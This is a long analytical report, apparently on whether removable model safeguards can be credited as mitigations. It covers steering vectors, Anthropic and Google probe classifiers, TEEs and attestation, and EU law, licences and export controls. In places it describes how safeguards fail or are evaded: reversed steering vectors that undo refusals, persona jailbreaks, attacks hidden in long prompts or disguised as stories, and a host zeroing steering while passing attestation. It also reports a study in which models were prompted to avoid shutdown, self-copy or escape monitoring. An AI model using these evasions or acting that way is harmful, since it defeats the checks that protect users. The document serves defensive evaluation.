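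A model can get a perfect score for truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to every question, so the researchers also measured how informative the answers were. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as they strengthened the steering. The gains on three other sets of questions were smaller. The researchers did not claim that the method was close to ensuring truthful answers by itself.

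Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs of contrasting prompts, made it easy to repeat this kind of experiment for other traits, such as sycophancy. But *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies in which steering varied a lot from case to case, often had no effect, and worked poorly on prompts unlike those used to find the vector.

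### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer could also try to change a model's behaviour by simply telling it what to do in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering and similar controls on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The researchers tried to make the models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

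They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a passage, measured as the chance that a passage containing the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a low-cost form) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to steer and detect) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
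| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Steering vectors are usually made by subtracting one average activation from another. This method was among the best for detection, but for control it scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Prompting also scored much higher on the larger model, while this kind of steering did not. Strengthening any of the vectors made the model follow its instructions less well.

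In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many separate features. Choosing and labelling the features with supervision greatly improved the autoencoders' score, bringing it close to LoRA's, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

AxBench is indirect evidence about safety, because getting a model to mention a bridge is a different task from keeping weapons advice out of its answers, and nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the controls. Users can write prompts that contradict the developer's instructions, so prompting may be a weaker safeguard than its score suggests. Even so, a system prompt, the standing instructions that a host puts before every conversation, takes almost no effort to add and is as easy to remove as a steering hook. A developer who wants credit for steering should at least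 show that it prevents more harm than a good system prompt would.

### Steering only the harmful requests

A refusal vector added to every request makes the model refuse harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, gave an example in which a steered model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their solution was a second vector, c, that represents a type of request:

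h → h + f · αv

The switch f is 1 if the similarity between the activation h and c passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold, and whether the similarity must be above or below it, depend on the model and the layer. The researchers chose both by searching for the settings that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Once f is 1, the software adds the refusal vector v for the rest of the answer.

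The researchers tested conditional steering on 450 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. It raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little refusal training, from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. A Qwen 1.5 model went from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful requests and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B, which gets its refusals from training, refused 88.4% of the harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. So conditional steering brought weakly protected models to about the level of ordinary refusal training. It also beat prompting in most cases when the researchers tried to restrict a model to a single subject.

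Harmful requests are rare, so even a 2.2-percentage-point increase in refusals of harmless requests can add far more mistaken refusals than correct ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the Qwen figures imply about 45 more correct refusals and about 22,000 more mistaken ones. The harmless requests were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, and a nurse's question about overdoses would be a harder test. The harmful requests were plain ones, so the results apply to careless or unsophisticated users and hardly at all to people who use jailbreaks.

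More recent methods are designed to be more selective. *GAPS* (2026) describes one that selects which numbers in the activation to steer, based on whether each number helps to distinguish the unwanted concept and whether the concept seems to be present at that moment.

### Keeping a model in character

Some harmful answers come from a model drifting out of its usual role as a helpful assistant. Researchers represent roles and character traits with persona vectors, which they compute from activations much as they do other steering vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to combine these vectors into an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average activation over many role-playing personas from the average when the model answers in its usual role.

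*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this direction to limit activations instead of always shifting them. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest acceptable position along it, the rule is

h → h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation points along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. An activation at 6 stays as it is, and one at 3 moves up by 2. The researchers set τ near the position of the model's typical answers as an assistant, so the limit mostly affects conversations that have drifted away from it.

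The limit was tested on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply. Without the limit, they produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is probably the best result so far for steering as a safeguard on fairly large models.

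After a 60% cut, models would still give harmful answers to roughly 26% to 35% of these jailbreaks. The researchers also chose the layers and τ using the same tests on which they report the result, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller. Requests to write in a particular voice were among those that moved models away from the assistant persona, so the limit might also make a model worse at fiction, which none of the four tests would detect.

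The study's results are more encouraging for accidental harm. In simulated conversations, models stayed in character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to jailbreak them. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B gradually began to encourage suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress, and the limit reduced this behavior. A host that keeps such a limit on could protect the people least likely to remove it. But this was one of only a few case studies, and a developer would need many more such conversations to estimate e for this kind of harm.

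### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

Steering a model for one purpose can weaken an unrelated safeguard. Li and colleagues steered six models, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, towards traits unrelated to refusal, then gave them 100 harmful requests. Steering alone usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. But when they steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness", unsafe answers rose from 4% to 42%. Combining the steering with a simple jailbreak raised them to 80%.

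A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, but steering towards hostility to LGBTQ people made them refuse harmful requests more often. The effect depended on the angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. In five of the six models, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in their effect on one of the jailbreaks. The smallest model showed no such pattern, and within the Qwen family the effect grew with model size.

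A developer can reduce the problem by removing the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction. If r is that direction, with length 1, the corrected vector is

v − ⟨v, r⟩r

If the refusal direction is r = (1, 0, 0) and the steering vector is v = (−0.4, 0.9, 0.2), the correction changes the steering vector to (0, 0.9, 0.2). The original vector would have pushed the model away from refusing by 0.4 for each unit of strength, while the corrected one doesn't push it along the refusal direction at all. Li and colleagues found that this correction consistently reduced the effect of steering on safety.

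In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two steering vectors that a company might well use in a product. One made models more willing to answer, and the other made them write in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers computed both vectors from harmless examples and tested them on three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The compliance vector reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak. Even the JSON vector, which improved Llama 2 7B's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, raised the share of harmful requests that model answered from zero to 11.5%. The compliance vector also raised the success rate of an automated jailbreak on Llama 2 from 77% to 95%.

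Xiong and colleagues attribute this partly to the first few words of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin and where steering changed the model's word choice most. A model that opens with a curly bracket instead of an apology tends to go on to answer. In a preliminary test, they reduced the damage by including harmful prompts among the examples used to compute the vector.

Standard tests of ability can miss the ways steering weakens a model's refusals. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that its steering method weakened refusals in some contexts but caused only limited changes on tests of knowledge and truthfulness. A company that checked only for a loss of ability could wrongly conclude that its steering was harmless.

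Steering vectors add together, which creates a practical problem for an assessor. Suppose a developer supplies a vector that pushes activations towards refusal by 1.0, and a host adds a formatting vector that pushes them the other way by 0.4, leaving a net push of 0.6. The host has kept the developer's safeguard on, so p is unchanged, but e may be much lower than the developer measured.

### Whether a model that is easy to steer is safer

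Steering works as a safeguard only if the model responds to it, but the same responsiveness can help an attacker. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steerability, which lets a developer get the behaviour it wants, from unauthorised steerability, which lets an attacker get behaviour the developer has tried to prevent. Safety requires more authorised steerability and security requires less of the unauthorised kind, but the two are hard to separate in an open-weight model.

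Hoscilowicz tested this by adding short instructions to the end of prompts rather than changing activations. In 76 scenarios that invited a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or behave in similar ways, Qwen3-30B Instruct did so 81.69% of the time when the instruction encouraged it and 2.82% of the time when the instruction forbade it. The gap was less than half as large for the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Training that makes a model more useful and easier to control therefore seems to have made it easier to misdirect as well.

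The experiment does not establish that steering is equally easy in both directions. It has no results for prompts without an added instruction, so we can't tell how far each instruction moved the model from its normal behaviour. It also used few scenarios, and another model did the scoring.

Experiments with activations suggest that reversing a steering vector can undo the safety behavior it adds. Lee and colleagues removed refusals for chosen subjects by reversing the sign of the vector that had added them. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that a refinement that made steering vectors more effective also made the reversed vectors better at undoing refusals in two models. But *The Assistant Axis* reported that steering models away from the assistant persona made jailbreaks only slightly more successful, perhaps because most of them already worked.

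On a developer's API, responsiveness to steering is mostly an advantage, because customers cannot change the activations. In an open release, where users can change them, claims that a model is safe because it steers well call for caution. Publishing the steering vector probably adds little danger, since anyone with the weights can compute a similar one from a few hundred prompts.

### Anthropic's probes for Claude

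The strongest evidence for representation-level control concerns probes and comes from companies that keep their weights private. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the model's activations as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a separate guard model examines the conversation, and the system combines the probe's score with the guard model's to decide whether to refuse.

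The probe takes little extra compute because it reads activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a 4-billion-parameter guard model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe was hard to train because the training labels apply to whole conversations, and many harmful conversations begin innocently. The researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it, and gave most weight in training to the places where the score was highest. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the best probe let through harmful answers in about 1.4% of cases. This nearly matched a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

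The probe and the guard model also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two guard models, and combining them worked better than using either alone. This partly addresses the earlier concern that layered safeguards may all miss the same disguised requests.

Anthropic tested the full system on a month of real traffic to Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those flags would have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

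The paper's main comparison is between the final system's 0.05% refusal rate and the 0.38% increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured for the original system on 5,000 conversations. This makes the improvement look larger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the older design on production traffic, and it refused only 0.073%. An intermediate system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new system needs only 3.5% of the extra computation that the older design needed. The original system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, so the new overhead is probably around 1%.

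People hired to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, but no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight. The older design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce 3.7 in 198,000. If the new system were no more robust than the old one, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is clearly strong, but the evidence that it is more robust is thin. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the intermediate system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

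### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These can be hard to tell apart from requests by people defending their own systems. They compared the probes, which read only the user's input, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a guard model.

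| Type of input | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
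| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless words barely changes the result. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score. It was trained only on short prompts yet caught 97% of the attacks hidden in long ones. Training a probe on long prompts gave similar overall results but cost 22 times as much.

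The selected probe had an overall error rate similar to the guard model's, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the error rate, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

The probe detects 91% of harmful requests in short attacks, but only 58% when an attacker has another model rewrite each request as a story. That 42% miss rate is high, and an assessor who saw only the figure for short attacks would not know about it. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Neither detection rate is e itself, because a detected request might have done no harm and the model might still refuse a missed one.

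Google's false-alarm rates, though much higher, are not comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%. Anthropic's figure covers all traffic, very little of which concerns weapons, and comes from a probe and a guard model working together. Google's selected probe would wrongly flag about one in 15 people who ask legitimate security questions.

Both companies can rely on these probes because they run the models themselves. Neither paper describes steering as part of the production system. Each probe is fitted to one model's activations, so each new model needs its own probe and tests, and the figures for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't necessarily apply to their successors.

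### What a developer would need to show

A developer who wants credit for a safeguard should first identify the harm it is supposed to reduce. An improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA is not evidence that a steering vector reduces weapons misuse or bad advice to people in distress. The test should compare the model with the safeguard, without it, and with a carefully written system prompt instead. It should also score the content of the answers as well as count refusals. Models steered towards the assistant persona often engaged with a harmful question but gave a harmless answer, which a count of refusals would miss.

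The developer should choose the strength and layers on one set of prompts and report results on another, as Wu and colleagues did. If a model does the scoring, people need to check its scores. The judge in *The Assistant Axis* agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers. That agreement is high enough to detect a 60% fall in a very common harm, but too low to show that a harm had fallen from 1% of answers to 0.5%.

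The effect also has to hold across the ways people use the model. The experiments above vary the subject, prompt length and number of turns, but none compares languages. A vector computed from English prompts may work less well in Swahili, and a developer with users in many countries should test for this. Results for each language and type of prompt matter more than the average, since the simple Gemini probe looked tolerable on short attacks but missed nearly all attacks in long prompts.

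Tests of these safeguards need more prompts than researchers usually use. If a safeguard has no failures in n independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and doing so separately in ten languages takes about 30,000.

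A safeguard should count as a mitigation for deliberate misuse only if it has been tested against attackers who know about it and can adapt to it. Conditional steering's results on plain requests would support a claim about ordinary users only. Anthropic's tests are a reasonable model for testing against deliberate misuse because the results include the hours spent, the number of attempts and how much detail the successful attacks extracted. An assessor can use this information to judge whether a likely attacker would try harder than the testers did.

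To show how much the intervention disrupts ordinary use, the developer should report the number of mistaken refusals per million requests, since the percentage of harmless test prompts refused doesn't show the scale. The test should include people whose legitimate work comes closest to the harm, such as security staff, nurses and novelists. General ability tests are still worth running, but a model can pass them all and be much worse for one of these groups.

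Finally, the evidence applies only to the configuration the developer tested. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever its strength, its layers or the vector itself changes. A host that adds its own vector for JSON is running a different configuration. The developer or the host needs to test the two vectors together before the developer claims credit for protecting that host's users.

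## Whether removal can be prevented, detected or made unlawful

A developer can try to keep people to the configuration it tested, either by distributing the model in a form that won't run without the safeguard or by relying on regulation and contracts. Both approaches can work on identifiable companies with customers and something to lose, but few methods work on someone who runs a model anonymously to do harm.

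### Encrypting the weights

A developer could publish encrypted weights instead of readable ones, and control what people need in order to use them.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, so the weights would stay unreadable even on the user's own machine. Hoscilowicz notes that it is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation and widely considered impractical for large generative models. If it were 1,000 times slower, a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours. Encryption also wouldn't force the user to steer the model, because the user still chooses which operations to run, so the developer would have to fold the steering vector into the weights before encrypting them.

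A faster option is to decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals to encrypt a model's parameters and manage the keys on the graphics processor (GPU), so that nobody could run or modify the model without authorisation. They consider this promising, but nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of a frontier model.

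Most of today's TEEs have too little capacity for a large model, so some designs protect only part of it. Gomes describes TBNet, which splits a model into one branch inside the TEE and one outside, and lets information pass only into the TEE. This cuts the protected memory needed by a factor of up to 2.45. DistilLock scrambles the model so that ordinary GPUs can do most of the computation while the TEE handles authorisation. Both designs are meant to stop people copying a model. To keep a safeguard running, a developer would also have to make the protected part stop working if the safeguard were removed.

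### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Running software inside a TEE is called confidential computing. Remote attestation lets the machine prove to an outsider which software it is running. A developer could combine them with encrypted weights to keep steering on at a host:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves one version of the serving software, with the steering vector and its strength built in.
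2. The host loads the software into the TEE, and the processor calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and the hash, and sends the decryption key only if both are correct.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering prompts.

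If the host deletes the hook, the hash changes and the key never arrives. But if the software reads the steering strength from a separate settings file that the hash doesn't cover, the host can set the strength to zero and still pass the check. Even when attestation shows that the approved steering is present, it doesn't show that the steering works, because the host controls whatever happens outside the TEE. The host can write its own system prompt, disguise harmful requests before they reach the model, or use another model to fill in what the first one left out.

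A check at start-up can also miss later changes. Gomes describes TALOS, which watches for injected code and other anomalies while a protected program runs, and prevents anyone from cloning the program. For programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored state, another system, Keyfort, pauses the program for 10 milliseconds to update it and 0.7 seconds to move it to another machine. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B would fit in 16 kilobytes, but the model's weights take up about a million times as much space, so these figures are little help in estimating the overhead of protecting a large model.

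The main drawback of TEEs so far is speed. Gomes cites a test by Dong and Wang in which a small DeepSeek model produced 25.67 tokens a second in a TEE on an Intel processor, compared with 10.25 on an ordinary processor. This is surprising because a TEE adds work, and the two set-ups may have differed in other ways. GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors, so a host that gave up its GPUs to use a TEE would lose far more speed than it would from encryption alone. A related study found that data travelled unencrypted between the processor and the GPU, which Nvidia's confidential-computing extensions are meant to fix. Gomes concludes that TEEs are now practical for small models but not yet for frontier models.

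Attestation is useful for honest hosts even if the weights are public, because it could supply some of the missing evidence about p. Gomes also mentions Laminator, a framework that uses hardware to certify properties such as a model's accuracy. A similar certificate might cover the model's refusal rate on a standard set of prompts.

Attestation does not stop misusers who have a readable copy of the weights, because they can run it on any machine. If the developer releases only encrypted weights, misusers have to break the hardware or steal a key to get a readable copy. But once one person publishes that copy, other misusers can use it too, as with stripped models.

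A model that people can run only in this way is not open-weight in the ordinary sense, because users cannot study the parameters or fine-tune them freely. It is closer to an API that runs on the customer's machine and lets users keep their data on their own premises. An assessor should credit its safeguards as they would an API's, with a deduction for the risk that someone extracts the weights.

### Rules built into chips

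Some researchers want to build such checks into AI chips. Gomes describes Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal to put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use complies with a set of rules. The chip's owner or a group of states could set and update the rules. Chips without an internet connection could run on licences that expire unless renewed.

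Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would log training runs above a certain size, tie the most capable models to particular attested installations, and check in periodically or lose some of their abilities. None would detect a missing steering hook. The logging rule would also miss most attempts to strip refusal training, because they need very little computing power. A later rule could require approved serving software, but the chip would then have to recognise when it was running a particular model, which might be hard if the user had disguised the model.

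FlexHEG would also depend on a few companies, mainly Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Existing chips would keep working for years with few or no such checks. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which also allowed a long transition. The comparison works for honest companies, which replace their equipment regularly. It is less reassuring about misuse, because replacing each old refrigerator helps the ozone layer, but replacing most old chips doesn't stop a misuser who still has one machine that can run the model.

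### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on providers, so the EU could discourage people from removing safeguards by treating anyone who does so as the provider of a new model. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as published by the trade news site PPC Land (2025), a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

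The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Anyone who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other models.

Leaving out a steering hook takes no training computation, and fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes very little. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 operations. The threshold is a third of 10^25, roughly 8 million times as many. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the modifications that matter most for safety fall far below the threshold.

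A regulator could still argue that removing a safeguard significantly changed the systemic risk, since the compute test is only indicative. That argument would probably be hard to sustain, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third test as the criterion. A host that never installed the hook may not have modified the model at all. Another Commission FAQ may support the argument slightly better, since CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that duties may also shift with operational control over the resulting system.

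The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do not appear to have changed since 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025, so the firm's date is probably a mistake.

The gap exempts the person who removes the safeguard, but not the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and few changes are easier to foresee than someone leaving out an optional hook.

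Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot avoid having its model classified as posing a systemic risk by pointing to safeguards it has added or plans to add. It can count them only afterwards, when it shows how it is managing the risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to recall a model.

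### High-risk systems and intimate images

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, are better suited to removable safeguards because they don't depend on computing power. Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

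Suppose a hospital buys a system for prioritising emergency patients, and the instructions require a guard model that blocks unsafe advice. If the hospital turns the guard model off to get faster answers, it breaks the instructions. If the system met the legal requirements only because of the guard model, the hospital may also take on the provider's duties.

A company can also become a provider by putting a general-purpose model to a new use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that this may happen when someone modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance extends this to companies that configure or fine-tune a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapted an open-weight model to rank job applicants could not simply blame the model's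 developer for a missing safeguard.

A July 2026 EU amendment postponed the start of these duties and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible if the provider has not taken adequate safety measures.

| EU rule | Start date | Would switching off a safeguard count? |
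|---|---|---|
| Modifying a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Probably not, because it uses no training compute |
| Substantially modifying a high-risk system, and deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices | Yes, if the instructions require the safeguard or the system's compliance depends on it |
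| Ban on generating abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 | Yes, if it leaves the provider's system without adequate safety measures |

The ban is the closest the EU has come to making it unlawful to run a model without safeguards, though it covers only one kind of harm. Paul, Weiss reports that the measures lawmakers discussed include filtering training data, refusal training, and classifiers that screen prompts and outputs. A removable classifier can therefore help a company comply as long as the company keeps it on. It is less clear whether publishing a classifier alongside downloadable weights would be adequate.

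All these rules bind businesses and public bodies much more effectively than individuals. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes abuse images at home is already breaking other laws, so an additional duty to keep a filter on would make little difference.

### Licence terms

A developer could license a model on the condition that anyone who hosts it keeps its safeguards on. Apache 2.0, the most popular licence, rules this out because it grants broad, unconditional rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counts 223 of the top 500 models under Apache 2.0. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) shows that gpt-oss also uses it, so OpenAI cannot use that licence to make hosts run a guard model.

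Other licences do impose conditions. The one for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that such licences can express what developers expect of users but are not enough on their own to govern downstream harms. Meta's licence for Llama 3 treats companies with more than 700 million users differently. A developer could likewise apply a safeguard condition only to large hosts, which are the easiest to find and sue.

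In the EU, a licence that bans users from removing a safeguard such as a steering vector would probably make the model ineligible for the open-source exemption from documentation duties. The Commission grants the exemption only if the licence lets people use and alter the model freely. It accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a ban on removal restricts alteration. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption anyway, so their developers wouldn't lose it by adding such a ban.

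A separate contract with each large host would work better than a public licence. It could require the host to provide attestation, allow audits and install a corrected steering vector within a set number of days. Neither a licence nor a contract will deter someone planning a cyberattack, who already risks much worse than a lawsuit.

### Hosting platforms

Once a developer has published a model's weights, Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to shift to distribution platforms and deployers, and they describe these as the main remaining means of control. Sites such as Hugging Face can restrict downloads or take down stripped models, but enforcement has been patchy, as with the abliterated copies of GLM-5.3. The number of models makes moderation difficult. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

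Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing a variant to its original model and for watermarking weights so that copies remain identifiable after changes. People can defeat both with some effort, but a platform could use them to find stripped copies that an uploader has renamed. This would at least make such copies harder for casual users to obtain.

None of this helps when someone runs a model without its steering hook, because there is no altered file to detect. Removing the unsteered file would mean removing the official release. Platforms that also run models for customers could install the hook themselves, but the EU's rules on general-purpose models give them little obligation to do so. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider.

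### Liability

Liability law could give hosts a financial reason to keep safeguards on without the law having to specify which safeguards. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, under which companies that deploy modified models can be liable for defects. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it probably wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who shares a model with its safeguards removed, but it would apply to a company selling access to the same model.

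How much liability changes a host's behaviour depends on how often injured people win in court. Suppose a guard model costs a host €200,000 a year and prevents €500,000 in injuries. If the host had to pay for all of those injuries, running the guard would save it money. If only one in five victims could prove that the missing guard caused the injury, the host's expected payments would fall to €100,000, and leaving the guard out would save it money. Regulators could raise the expected payments by requiring hosts to record which safeguards were running, which would give victims evidence to use in court.

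It is also unclear who should pay. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for models modified after release as an open question. A sensible division would hold the host liable if it dropped a safeguard the developer had told it to use, and the developer liable if the safeguard was faulty or the developer never warned hosts that they needed one. Gomes acknowledges that liability does not address non-commercial misuse. Courts also could not make someone who used a model to cause a pandemic pay for the damage, even if the police identified them.

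### Export controls and chokepoints

Governments can also pressure the companies people need to obtain or run a model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Controls on a hosted model can take effect immediately. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The legal basis is uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply.

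No such order could have withdrawn an open-weight model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* explains that open-weight models have so far avoided US export licensing because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls on these models. Such controls would also do little about misuse within the United States, because domestic use involves no export.

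MacCarthy is more optimistic about enforcement. He wants the US to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and argues that most people would still need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them. US law can reach all of these companies. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid them. He accepts that hosts in other countries are a gap, and proposes that the US close it by cooperating with China and making safety rules a condition of access to the US market.

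This would work well on honest companies, which would have no reason to risk using a banned model. It might also stop amateurs who cannot find a copy or afford the hardware. It would be less effective against skilled misusers, who need to obtain the weights only once, and against anyone using a model small enough for a laptop. A licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any such system should include free-speech protections either way.

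Computing power is easier to control than files. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on who the customer is, regardless of whether it runs a model with safeguards.

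A future rule could make safeguards a condition of renting large amounts of computing power. Cloud companies would have trouble checking compliance, because a customer who rents a whole machine chooses the software it runs. Confidential computing makes checking harder, since it hides the customer's work from the machine's owner. It could lock a steering hook in place, but it can also conceal that a customer has left the hook out, unless the cloud company requires an attestation report.
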